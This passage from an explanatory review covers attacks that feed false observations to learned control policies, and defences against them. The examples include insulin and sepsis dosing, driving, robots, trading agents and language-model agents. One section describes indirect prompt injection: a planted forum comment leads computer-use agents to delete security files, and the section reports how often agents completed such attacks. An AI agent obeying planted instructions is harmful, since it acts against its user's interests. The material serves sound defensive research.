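where each $\Delta G$ is the change in glucose over 30 minutes. If the program expects a fall of 20 and observes a fall of 60, the difference is −20 − (−60) = 40, and delivery stops. This would happen if exercise had made the patient unusually sensitive to insulin. After two hours without a return to normal, the user has to take over the dosing. In 90 days of Bob's data, the check failed 9 percent of the time, but never for longer than 65 minutes.

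A sensor stuck at 400 produces the opposite pattern. After a large dose, the program might expect a fall of 100 and observe no change. The difference is −100, which passes the check. Venugopalan and colleagues treat glucose that falls less than expected as the less dangerous case, which is reasonable if the reading is true, but if it is false, the patient's real level may be falling fast. The check would stop delivery once the sensor recovered and the reading suddenly dropped, but the insulin would already be in the body.

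Some other safeguards try to predict harm. *KnowSafe* (2023) combines medical rules with a model learned from data to predict dangerous states and correct the dose. In simulated insulin systems with faults or attacks, it prevented 92.8 percent of hazards, compared with 50.9 percent for rules alone and 52.7 percent for a model learned only from data. These figures measure the outcomes of whole simulated treatments, so they are more relevant to patients than a detector's accuracy on single readings.

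*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a "shield" for policies trained by reinforcement learning, which predicts a patient's glucose and checks the controller's actions as it runs. Across 72 experimental settings, the shield increased time in range by up to 14 percent for strong controllers. The tests covered differences between patients but not attacks on the readings. A shield that bases its predictions on false readings could approve a harmful dose for the same reason the policy chose it.

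Niu and Lam list a second sensor among the possible countermeasures. It would address the weakness more directly, since an attacker would have to falsify both sensors' readings consistently. It would also add cost and require the patient to wear another device.

### Sepsis policies and the choices behind them

The best-known learned treatment policies in intensive care are for sepsis. They recommend doses of intravenous fluid, which increases the volume of circulating blood, and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. The policy's observation summarizes the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other information. A falsely low blood pressure reading could lead it to recommend more of a vasopressor than the patient needs, and the treatment would affect later measurements, as insulin does.

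Hardly any published work seems to attack a sepsis policy directly and follow what happens to the patient, and the same is true of policies that adjust ventilators. What researchers have studied is how much these policies depend on decisions made before training. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, examined a sepsis policy based on a refined version of the DQN. They varied five things:

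- the patient information in the input;
- the design of the network that summarises the patient's history;
- the length of each time step;
- the reward function;
- the random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters and other chance elements of training.

These modelling choices could change the learned policy significantly, and Lu and colleagues advised caution in interpreting its recommendations. However, the study did not test falsified patient data, and a difference between the policies from two training runs does not show that a small change in blood pressure would alter either policy's recommendation.

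If two training runs that differ only in their random seed recommend different doses for the same patient, that is a reason to check whether false readings could also change the dose. Different reward functions should sometimes produce different policies because they express different goals, but a seed contains no medical information, so the disagreement means that training has not settled which dose is better. Suppose one run rates a low dose at 0.71 and a high dose at 0.70, and another run reverses the two ratings. A slightly false reading could easily reverse them too. That would harm the patient only if one dose is in fact much better and the networks have failed to learn it.

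The time step also affects how much harm one false reading can do. Suppose a policy averages hourly blood pressures over four hours, and one reading is 20 units too low. The average is then only 5 units too low, but any wrong recommendation applies to the next four hours. A policy with one-hour steps receives the full error of 20 units but can correct its recommendation an hour later. Which policy is safer depends on how sharply the recommendation changes with blood pressure and how quickly the patient can recover.

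Researchers could measure this without involving patients. The method described earlier for finding the worst observation attack on a fixed policy would work on Choudhary and colleagues' sepsis simulator. They would first have to decide which states a false reading could plausibly make look like other states. The simulator's states are groups of similar patients, so changing one measurement may not move a patient to a different group.

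### When a person has to approve each dose

A sepsis policy normally advises a clinician, who decides what to do. Some insulin systems also require human approval. In the design described in *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025), a neural network predicts the patient's glucose, a phone app calculates a dose from the prediction, and the patient approves the dose before the pump delivers it. The prediction depends on sensor readings, so false readings can make a wrong dose look justified.

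Approval therefore helps to the extent that the person approving the dose knows something the policy doesn't. A nurse may recheck an alarming blood pressure with a cuff after noticing that the patient is alert and has warm hands. A person with diabetes can check a suspicious reading with a finger-prick test. Someone who looks only at the false reading and the recommended dose will probably find that the dose fits the reading.

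The fragile patient from earlier shows how much this might be worth. The attacker always reports the opposite of the truth, which reduces the four-step return from 4 to 0. Suppose a clinician reviews every decision, detects each false reading with a fixed probability, and gives the right treatment whenever they detect one.

| Share of false readings detected | Expected return |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
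| 50% | 1.55 |
| 80% | 2.88 |
| 100% | 4 |

Detecting half the false readings recovers less than half the lost return, because the patient may still be unstable from an earlier mistake. The calculation assumes that detections are independent. A clinician who finds one false reading would probably distrust the monitor for the rest of the shift, which would improve these figures. However, clinicians might check less often after months of reliable readings, and the results would then be worse.

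Human approval is more practical for large, infrequent decisions, such as insulin for a meal or a change in sepsis treatment every few hours, than for frequent ones. An insulin controller makes 288 decisions a day, and nobody can review them all. Niu and Lam note that user manuals make patients responsible for monitoring their own devices, and call this unrealistic during sleep and many daily activities. Some glucose sensors also have no display of their own, so the user can't compare the sensor's measurement with the number that reached the controller.

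A person can also intervene without approving every dose. GlucOS alerts the user only when glucose seems to be heading too low, and five of the six students adjusted the settings to suit themselves. But the alerts use the same sensor as the controller, so a false reading that hides a fall in glucose also prevents the alert.

A treatment that the policy fails to recommend is harder to catch than an excessive one. If a false reading leads to an excessive dose, the app displays the dose and the patient can refuse it. If a falsely normal reading leads the app to recommend nothing, the patient may have nothing to approve or refuse. A hospital could reduce this risk by having clinicians review the patient at fixed times, whether or not the policy has recommended a change.

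## Has the same weakness been measured in vehicles, robots and language-model agents?

Researchers can let a simulated car crash or a robot drop a bottle without hurting anyone, so they have tested attacks over whole episodes more often in these fields than in medicine. Many of the systems tested learned by imitating examples instead of maximising a reward. They are still policies, since each action affects what they observe next, and success or failure at the task can serve as the return.

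### Driving

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in the CARLA city simulator. All three complete the test routes without errors when nothing interferes. The attacker knows the parameters of the network that processes the camera images, but cannot alter the GPS signal or the program's code. The attacker can place one printed patch at a chosen spot and cannot change it afterwards. The patch doesn't have to be inconspicuous, so its size is the main limit. The patch is part of the scene, but it works like an observation attack because it affects the drive only by changing what the program does.

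Patches designed to make the car brake stopped it under all three programs, and none completed its route. The pattern mattered, because a patch of random noise didn't stop TCP.

Patches designed to change the steering failed. One made TCP's network plan a path to the left, towards the oncoming lane, but the car stayed in its lane. When the network's path points too far from the next GPS target, TCP discards the path and steers towards the target. With that rule switched off, the attack forced the car out of its lane. NEAT kept to its route even without its rules, probably because of the controller that converts the planned path into steering commands. Testing either network alone would have made these attacks look successful.

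*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) attacked the cameras of two other driving programs in the CARLA simulator, without access to the programs. It measured a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. One attack blurs the image, as sound waves aimed at a camera's stabiliser can. Another adds ghost objects while changing each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels.

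| Attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | Every frame | 0.13 | 1.47 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects | Every frame | 23.4 | 70 |
| Ghost objects | Every 4th | 1.13 | 70 |
| Ghost objects | Every 11th | 60 | 42 |

With every frame blurred, Transfuser still covered 65 percent of the route, but its penalties were equivalent to about twelve collisions with other vehicles. Blurring only about two frames a second lowered its score by 64 points.

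The smaller differences in the table are not reliable. Every run used the same 1,130-metre route, and one collision or red-light violation changes the score by 30 points or more. Interfuser drives so cautiously that it ran out of time even when it wasn't attacked, yet it scored a perfect 100 in some runs with electromagnetic interference in its cameras. The study shows that heavy, visible blur can ruin a drive, but it can't show how the damage grows with the budget.

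### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot", and outputs a robot's movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) attacked one such model, OpenVLA. Their attacker sees only the opening part of a task and uses information from inside the model to design a single patch, which stays in view for the rest of the task. They tested a printed patch mounted in front of a real robot arm.

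Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used a patterned ball to attack two models, Pi0 and RDT, without access to the models' internals. They ran tasks in a simulator with slightly different patterns on the ball, and adjusted the pattern in whichever direction disrupted the robot more. They then 3D-printed the ball and placed it near a real two-armed robot.

| Model and task | Object in view | Success without it | Success with it |
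|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, bottle into pot | Patch, 18 × 18 cm | 72% | 12% |
| OpenVLA, tiger from one bowl to another | Patch, 18 × 18 cm | 58% | 8% |
| Pi0, average of five tasks | Ball, 3 cm radius | 60.2% | 28.4% |
| RDT, average of five tasks | Ball, 3 cm radius | 43.2% | 17.6% |

Wang and colleagues ran 50 trials of each task under each condition, so the drops are far too large to be chance. But neither study reports the effect of an ordinary patch or a plain ball. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) makes that comparison for OpenVLA on simulated tasks. The robot succeeded 76.5 percent of the time with nothing added, 60.5 percent with an ordinary patch and never with an optimised one. So 16 percentage points of the loss came from having an unfamiliar object in view, and the other 60.5 came from the optimised pattern. Part of the ball's effect may also come simply from its being on the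 table.

Attacks aimed at the outcome again did more damage than attacks aimed only at the movements. Yang and colleagues designed their pattern to cause task failure, push the arm off its path and make it shake. Without the first aim, the pattern lowered RDT's success rate on the easier simulated tasks by 18.6 points instead of 32.3. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that it also matters which inputs are changed. Under a fixed budget, a simulated wheeled robot still reached its goal when they spread the changes evenly over its inputs, but failed when they concentrated them on the inputs covering what lay ahead.

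The robots could sometimes recover. In a demonstration in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a printed patch made a real robot arm move to a position the attacker had chosen and stay there, but the arm resumed its task when the researchers removed the patch. Wang and colleagues found short, tightly constrained tasks harder to disrupt, because the robot could correct small deviations before the end. In long tasks the deviations accumulated, and the robot often ran out of time.

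### Opponents that only make legal moves

An attacker who shares the environment with a policy may not need to tamper with anything to make it fail. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained opponents for simulated robots that already played two-player games well. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The attacker controls the blocker, can make any move the game allows, and learns by reinforcement learning against a runner whose policy is fixed. The trained blocker hardly tried to block. It fell over and lay in strange positions, the runner stumbled, and the blocker won 86 percent of its games.

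To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed value. The blinded runner won 99 percent of its games against the same blocker, so the blocker had been winning by influencing what the runner saw. The blinded runner did worse against ordinary blockers.

In McMahan and colleagues' terms, this is an attack on the true state. The runner's observations are accurate, so checking the sensors for tampering would find nothing. The perturbation budget is also the wrong measure, because the attacker's limits are the rules of the game and the strength of its body.

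In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write the reward that trains such an opponent. In simulated sumo wrestling, for example, the attacker earns a bonus for unbalancing the victim as well as for winning. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes a test platform that surrounds a driving program with vehicles meant to create difficult situations. Their manoeuvres lowered the scores of two programs, UniAD and VAD, and caused collisions without interfering with the cameras.

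### Text as an observation

A language-model agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools to open web pages or run commands, for example. *LivePI* (2026) describes the agent as a policy $\Pi$. At step $t$, a program turns the current context $C_t$ into the model's input $x_t = \Gamma(C_t)$, and the model chooses an action $u_t = \Pi(x_t)$. The context can include emails, web pages and the results of earlier tool calls.

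Someone who plants text in one of these sources changes $x_t$, which may change $u_t$. The user's files and bank balance change only when the agent acts on the text, so this is another example of the action route. Security researchers call this attack **indirect prompt injection**.

The analogy fails in two ways. First, the attacker is limited by where it can write, such as in a forum comment, and by what text the agent will treat as genuine, rather than by a small numerical budget such as one brightness level per pixel. An SA-MDP can still describe the attack, because its set of permitted observations $B(s)$ can contain anything. But the bounds on lost reward are useful only when false observations barely shift the policy's actions, and one sentence can change an action completely.

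Second, text can give the agent a new goal. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) distinguishes two aims an attacker might have. In outcome manipulation, the agent still does the user's task but gets a worse result, such as buying a copy of a watch instead of the original. In control-flow hijacking, it abandons the task and does something else, such as wiring money to the attacker. An attacker can also make a game-playing policy serve another goal, as Tretschk and colleagues did in Pong, but has to produce a suitable false image for every move, whereas a language-model agent can read the goal once and work out the steps itself.

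### Agents that use a computer

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate isolated copies of a desktop computer and several websites. The attacker can write only where ordinary users can, in forum comments, chat messages and shared files. For example, a user might ask the agent to install software by following a forum post where the attacker has planted a comment claiming that another command must be run first. That command might delete security files or stop a system service.

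The table shows results from complete tasks. Liao and colleagues chose 50 cases in which attacks had worked especially well before, so the rates don't estimate how often planted text misleads agents in general.

| Agent | Never reached the text | Recognised the attack | Completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, user approves everything | 11 | 0 | 21 of 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 0 | 25 of 50 |
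| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 3 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 50 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet often avoided harm only because it got lost before reaching the planted text. When Liao and colleagues started it on the page containing that text, the attack succeeded in all 50 cases. Tests that begin mid-episode can therefore overstate the harm a weak agent would do, but they also indicate what an agent that navigates better might do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public competition, used tests of this kind and describes its results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. Opus 4.5 rarely got lost and completed the most attacks. Opus 4.6 navigated just as well but recognised half the attacks.

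Operator can also stop and ask the user before a risky action. If the user refuses whenever Operator raises an alarm, the number of completed attacks falls from 21 to 5.

The planted text did not reduce the agents' success at the user's own task. If the return measures only whether the software was installed, an episode in which the agent also deleted the user's files still gets a perfect score. The same problem arose with the attacker that raised a policy's reward while making it break its safety limit.

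### Agents that trade shares

Trading agents have a more natural return, which is money. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replayed one month of US share prices to two language-model agents, each starting with $5,000. One agent chose its own tools and the other followed a fixed sequence of steps.

| What the attacker falsified | Agent | Return without attack | Return with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
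| News and social-media posts | Flexible | 11.59% | 5.26% |
| Its holdings of a share, always shown as zero | Flexible | 7.81% | 9.83% |
| Its holdings, always shown as a fixed positive amount | Fixed steps | 0.91% | −61.02% |

The attacks on holdings are pure observation attacks because they changed only the figure shown to the agent and left the record of actual trades correct. The fixed-step agent was shown shares it no longer had and kept selling. The rules allowed it to sell borrowed shares, so it owed more and more of them as prices rose, and it finished with $1,928.82. The flexible agent was shown no shares and kept buying. The attack increased its return because the price rose, but the same error would have lost money in a falling market. The experiment covered only one month of prices and had no trading fees, so it is better evidence of how such errors build up than of how much money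 an attacker could expect to take.

A brief attack can also affect a long episode. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes the study Adversarial News, which altered headlines on a single day using hidden text and lookalike letters. Annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by as much as 17.70.

False information may be a greater danger to trading agents than new goals. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) notes that strict trading policies resist attacks on an agent's instructions, but that any text the agent reads can mislead it. One kind of planted content never succeeded when it was explicitly marked as adversarial, but succeeded 46 percent of the time when blended into the agent's feed. The study counted individual trading decisions, so this figure doesn't show how much money the attack would cost over time.

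### Which findings apply to medicine?

A false record of active insulin would be a close medical counterpart to the false holdings. If the record always showed zero, an insulin controller would respond to high glucose by dosing again, even while insulin from earlier doses was still active. The attacks on RL4BG falsified the glucose readings, so they don't show how much damage a false insulin record would do.

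TCP's resistance to steering attacks should also carry over to insulin controllers, under the same conditions. Its rule worked because the patch could not alter the GPS signal, and a false glucose sensor reading likewise can't alter a finger-prick test. The rule corrected only steering, so the braking attack still succeeded. A cap on insulin doses is similarly limited, because it can't correct for a dose that the controller fails to give.

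The success rates of the patches, the ball and the blur depend on the policy taking images as input. A dosing policy that reads a few dozen numbers has no image to alter, so the robot results are weak evidence of how easily someone could mislead it. They are more relevant to a surgical robot guided by cameras.

A policy that acts less often gives people more time to catch an attack. A car that makes 20 decisions a second can crash before anyone notices a false image, whereas a sepsis policy that advises every four hours leaves time to repeat a measurement. But medical harm can be harder to undo, since a patient can't get rid of insulin that is already in the body, while the robot arm could resume its task as soon as the patch was gone.

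A blood pressure reading, even a false one, can't contain an instruction to pursue another goal, so prompt injection threatens only medical systems that read free text, such as a language-model agent that handles referral letters and patients' messages. For these systems, the invented symptoms in MedDialBench correspond to fake news, and an instruction hidden in a letter would correspond to the forum comment.

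Patients seldom have an opponent the way a runner does. GlucOS describes the nearest case, a carbohydrate attack. Protecting the sensor from tampering would not stop it.

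## Can a policy be made to keep its reward under attack?

Attacking a policy while it trains, the obvious defence, can ruin the policy. Developers of image classifiers routinely train them this way, and it helps, but it failed when Zhang and colleagues tried it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Without an attack, an ordinary PPO policy earned a reward of 3,167.6, a policy trained with attacks on half of its steps earned 174, and one trained with attacks on every step earned 6.1. The most damaging attack reduced these rewards to 734, 42 and 3.6 respectively.

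### Why training under attack can fail

A policy collects its own training data, while a classifier trains on the same images whatever it predicts. If a false observation topples the robot in its first few steps, the episode ends and the policy learns nothing about walking. The low reward also doesn't indicate which action would have been right, whereas an altered image still comes with the right label.

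*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a narrow bridge. Suppose a robot needs ten correct moves in a row to cross and earns its reward only on the far side. A half-trained policy that moves correctly nine times in ten crosses in 35 percent of episodes. If an attack reduces that to five times in ten, the robot crosses about once in a thousand episodes, which gives it very little to learn from. More training won't help if the attack removes all useful information from the observations, because then no policy can cross reliably.

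On Atari games, DQNs trained with attacks on half of their frames still learned to play but gained no protection. In Pong, for example, Zhang and colleagues measured a score of 10.1 without an attack and −21 with one, no better than an undefended DQN.

The collapse on Hopper isn't inevitable, but a policy can learn the task under attack and still be unprepared for a better attacker. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies against a similar attack and reported the one with median robustness. It earned 2,755 without an attack but only 291 under the most damaging one, less than half of what an undefended policy kept. They describe the attack used in training as relatively weak.

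### Penalising unstable actions

Zhang and colleagues' 2020 defence leaves the observations accurate while the policy gathers experience, so exploration works as usual. It then adds a penalty, or **regulariser**, to the training objective if a nearby false observation would change the policy's action. The idea comes from their bound on lost reward, which shrinks as the largest possible shift in action probabilities, $D$, shrinks. For a robot, the penalty uses the same measure of the shift in its joint commands as the MAD attack. The penalty for each state is half the largest shift that any permitted observation can cause there. Training has three steps:

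1. The policy acts on true observations, and the program records the states it visits.
2. For each recorded state, the program searches for the permitted false observation that would move the action furthest.
3. Training adjusts the network to earn more reward while reducing the penalty, which a weight $\kappa$ makes more or less important.

The search in step 2 can work like the MAD attack. Alternatively, convex relaxation calculates an upper bound on how much any permitted observation could change the action, and training lowers that bound.

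Suppose the worst false observation moves one joint command by 0.01 and the command's spread is 0.1. The squared ratio of shift to spread is $(0.01/0.1)^2 = 0.01$. The penalty for that state is half of this, 0.005, and $D$ is at most the square root of half the penalty, or 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is still too large for the bound to rule out a total loss. The theory therefore explains why the penalty should help, but the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

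The table gives the return without an attack, then the return under the most damaging of five attacks. The regularised policies used the gradient search.

| Robot | No defence | Attacks on half of training steps | Regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

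The regulariser roughly doubled the return that Hopper kept under attack, but the robot still lost 60 percent of its return. On Humanoid, the policy kept 92 percent of its return under attack, and its return without an attack also rose. Zhang and colleagues trained each kind of policy at least 15 times to check that the gain didn't depend on a lucky run.

For a DQN, the penalty applies when a false observation could bring another action's rating close to or above the preferred action's. With convex relaxation, the penalty worked very well on some games. In BankHeist, the score was 1,235 without an attack and 1,232 with one. In Freeway, the score was 30 with or without an attack, while an undefended DQN scored 34 without one.

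The penalty can make a policy too unresponsive, because a stable action isn't always a good one. In the 2021 paper's HalfCheetah experiments, the regulariser raised the return under attack from −660 to 3,028 but cut the ordinary return from 7,117 to 3,632. Increasing $\kappa$ doesn't solve the problem, and at the highest setting on Hopper the ordinary return fell to 1,436.

The method is still in use. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) combines it with attacked training inputs for teams finding routes through a shared space. The attacks are computed on a separate network that stays fixed during training. The developers release the saved version that scores highest on a separate set of attacked runs, even if another has a higher ordinary reward.

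### Training against an attacker that learns

A policy can be vulnerable even without a neural network. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues computed the best policy for a small grid with a goal and several traps. An attacker that could report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one repeatedly made the policy walk into a trap. Because the policy was a table, defending it required a different plan rather than a smoother network.

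Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains an attacker and a policy together:

1. The attacker stays fixed while the policy practises on the false observations it produces and learns to earn more reward.
2. The policy stays fixed while the attacker practises on it and learns to reduce that reward.
3. The two steps repeat until training ends.

Against a fixed attacker, the policy faces a partially observable problem, in which past observations can help reveal the true state. In the grid, a policy with a small memory almost eliminated the effect of the attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried ATLA with an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

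Each cell again gives the return without an attack, then the return under the most damaging attack. The tests included hundreds of attackers of six types, and each result comes from the policy with median robustness among 21.

| Defence | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Regulariser | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
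| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and regulariser | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Memory without ATLA gave little protection. Under attack, the reward of an LSTM policy with ordinary training fell to 784 on Hopper and −886 on HalfCheetah. Combining ATLA, memory and the regulariser worked best under attack on all four robots. On Ant, the regulariser accounted for most of the gain, perhaps because Ant has far more inputs for an attacker to exploit.

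ATLA does not cause the collapse that the first method did. One likely reason is that the attacker starts out untrained, so the policy can learn the basics before the attacks become effective. The drawback is that the developer has to train two networks.

In a simulator, the learning updates can also use the true states instead of the false ones. Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they tried this in ATLA. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) proposes a mixture for Q-learning, in which the policy acts on the false observation but learns from a target computed from the true states. This can work in a simulator, but hospital records rarely include a separate, error-free measurement of the patient's condition.

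### Planning for the worst case

A policy can also choose actions by how badly they could turn out. CARRL, a method for DQNs, calculates a lower limit on each action's value across every true state within the attacker's budget of the current observation. It then takes the action with the highest lower limit (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*). If treatment could be worth 1.0 to 2.0 and waiting 1.4 to 1.5, CARRL chooses to wait because 1.4 is higher than 1.0.

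That calculation covers only the present decision. WocaR, a 2022 method, also learns what an action is worth if attacks continue:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that a permitted false observation could trigger in the next state. The equation calculates value as if the attacker will make the policy take the worst action in this set, whereas ordinary Q-learning uses the best next action. Training then favours actions with both a high ordinary value and a high worst-case value. It needs less computation than ATLA because it does not require a separate attacker.

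*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) tested the WocaR defense on Hopper. The defended policy earned a reward of 3,136 without an attack and between 1,510 and 2,647 under three attacks. The undefended policy earned 4,128 without an attack and between 128 and 1,110 under the same three attacks.

Planning for the worst can make a policy too cautious. In a grid example from Schott and colleagues, where the attacker could alter the agent's movements, worst-case planning kept the agent away from its goal because the route passed too close to penalty cells. A cautious policy can still do badly under attack. In a simulated motorway task, Belaire and colleagues found that WocaR scored 6.15 under the MAD attack, while the undefended policy scored 13.63.

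### Treating the true state as uncertain

Belaire and colleagues base their own defence on the fact that a false observation still reveals something about the true one. If the attacker can move a reading by at most 5, the true value is within 5 of the one shown. A defender may also be able to guess which of these values is most likely, because an attacker would choose the false reading that does the most harm.

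Suppose a glucose monitor shows 150, and the true level might be 147 or 153. If the true level is 147, showing 150 shifts the controller's action by 0.2, but another reading could have shifted it by 0.8, the largest possible amount. If the true level is 153, showing 150 shifts the action by 0.6, which is the most any reading could. An attacker would therefore have less reason to show 150 if the true level were 147. A method called A3B scores each candidate by dividing the actual shift by the largest possible one, which gives 0.25 for 147 and 1 for 153. A softmax then converts these scores to probabilities of 32 and 68 percent.

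Training then estimates the **adversarial counterfactual error**, the difference between the policy's value if the observation were true and its value given the uncertainty. In practice, the program adds up a simpler gap over the episode. If an action would earn 1 at the level shown but only 0.8 on average over the likely true levels, the gap for that step is 0.2. The program subtracts a multiple of the total expected gap from the action's advantage, so PPO learns to prefer actions that work well across the likely states. Only training uses the probabilities, and the finished policy responds to the current observation as an ordinary policy would.

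The table gives the Hopper results from Belaire and colleagues. RADIAL is another method that penalises unstable actions. The Protected method stores several policies and learns during the attack which to use.

| Defence | No attack | MAD | PGD | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,128 | 1,110 | 128 | 167 |
| RADIAL | 3,737 | 2,401 | 3,070 | 2,288 |
| WocaR | 3,136 | 1,510 | 2,647 | 2,387 |
| Protected, without adaptation | 3,573 | 2,398 | 2,215 | 2,210 |
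| Protected, with adaptation | 3,652 | 2,512 | 2,221 | 2,896 |
| A3B | 3,766 | 3,370 | 3,465 | 2,580 |

A3B gave up 9 percent of the ordinary return and kept at least 2,580 under attack. On Walker2d, it kept at least 4,931 out of 5,341. After adapting, Protected did better than A3B under PA-AD on three of the four robots, but adapting takes about 800 complete episodes against the attacker, and in a hospital each episode would involve treating a patient.

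These scores can't be compared directly with the ATLA results. The budgets on Hopper were 0.15 for MAD and 0.1 for PGD, compared with 0.075 in the earlier work, and the undefended policies were different. The PA-AD attacker also trained for only 500 episodes against each policy, so one trained for longer might have reduced the reward further.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Schott and colleagues return to training under attack and try to fix what made it fail. They limit how much reward the training attacker can put out of reach. An attack is **reward-preserving** at level $\alpha$ if a policy adapted to it could still earn

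$$Q_{\text{attack}} \ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,\big(Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{worst}}\big)$$

from every state and action. $Q_{\text{clean}}$ is the best achievable value without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best achievable under the strongest permitted attack. If these are 100 and 20 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least 68 within reach. On the narrow bridge, this allows only tiny changes to the observations. On open ground, where the robot can recover from a wrong step, it allows large ones.

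The best achievable values are unknown for a large network, so the program estimates them from a slowly updated copy of the policy. A second network predicts the return for each size of attack. The program tries 40 sizes and finds the largest that should leave enough reward. It then draws the actual size at random, and 99 percent of the draws fall within that limit.

The value of $\alpha$ also determines how much ordinary reward the policy should give up for safety. Roughly, a safer route is preferable when it improves the worst case by more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the amount by which it reduces ordinary reward. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a detour that reduces ordinary reward by 10 units has to improve the worst case by more than 15.

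Schott and colleagues tested the reward-preserving method on a HalfCheetah policy that could already run well, training it for another 30 million steps under attack. The method worked best with $\alpha = 0.6$. Policies trained with a single attack size did well only near that size, though at that size they sometimes beat the reward-preserving method. Training with random sizes gave broader protection, but the reward-preserving method earned more across the range and also without an attack. This is early evidence, because the paper covers three training runs on one robot and plots the returns without listing their values.

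### Filtering the observations

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so some developers try to clean up the observations instead. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested seven filters that do this on policies for landing a spacecraft and driving on a motorway. They reported each result as a share of the policy's ordinary score, averaged over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05.

| Policy and attack | No filter | Averaging the last three observations | Rounding the values | Replacing suspicious observations |
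|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.634 |
| Lander, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −2.018 |
| Motorway, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.170 |

Averaging recovered some of the lander's lost score but nearly halved the score of a driving policy that the attack had not harmed. The filter that replaced suspicious observations did far more harm than the attacks, probably because it kept giving the policy outdated information. An insulin controller with such a filter would face the same risk, since a real but sharp drop in glucose may look suspicious.

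### What a certificate covers

All the scores so far come from particular attacks, and a better attack might reduce the return further. Each score is therefore only an upper bound on the worst-case return, whereas a certificate provides a lower bound.

An **action certificate** proves that no false observation within the budget can change the policy's action in a given state. For example, a program can track the range of values each layer of a network could produce. If it finds that the rating for treatment must stay between 2.5 and 3.0 and the rating for waiting between 1.6 and 2.1, no permitted false reading can make the controller wait.

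A **return certificate** covers the whole episode, and certifying every action is one way to get one. Zhang and colleagues did this for Pong in 2020. They trained a DQN with the convex-relaxation version of their regulariser and proved that changing each pixel by up to one brightness level could not alter any of its moves, which guaranteed its score of 21.

They also trained a DQN with the PGD version. It too scored a perfect 21 under the PGD attack, but they could not certify any of its actions. These results don't settle whether the policy is safe. Another attack might succeed, but the method of proof may also be too crude to certify that network even if it is robust.

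This approach fails when even one action lacks a certificate. In BankHeist, 98.4 percent of the actions had one, but the remaining 1.6 percent might change under attack and lead the game into states that the program never checked. Certifying 98.4 percent of the actions therefore doesn't guarantee 98.4 percent of the return. In Road Runner, only 47.5 percent of the actions had certificates, but the policy lost none of its return under a PGD attack.

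Zhang and colleagues concluded that most tasks have dynamics and rewards too complex for a return certificate to be possible. A year later, other researchers had found a way to avoid modelling the dynamics.

### From added noise to a floor on the return

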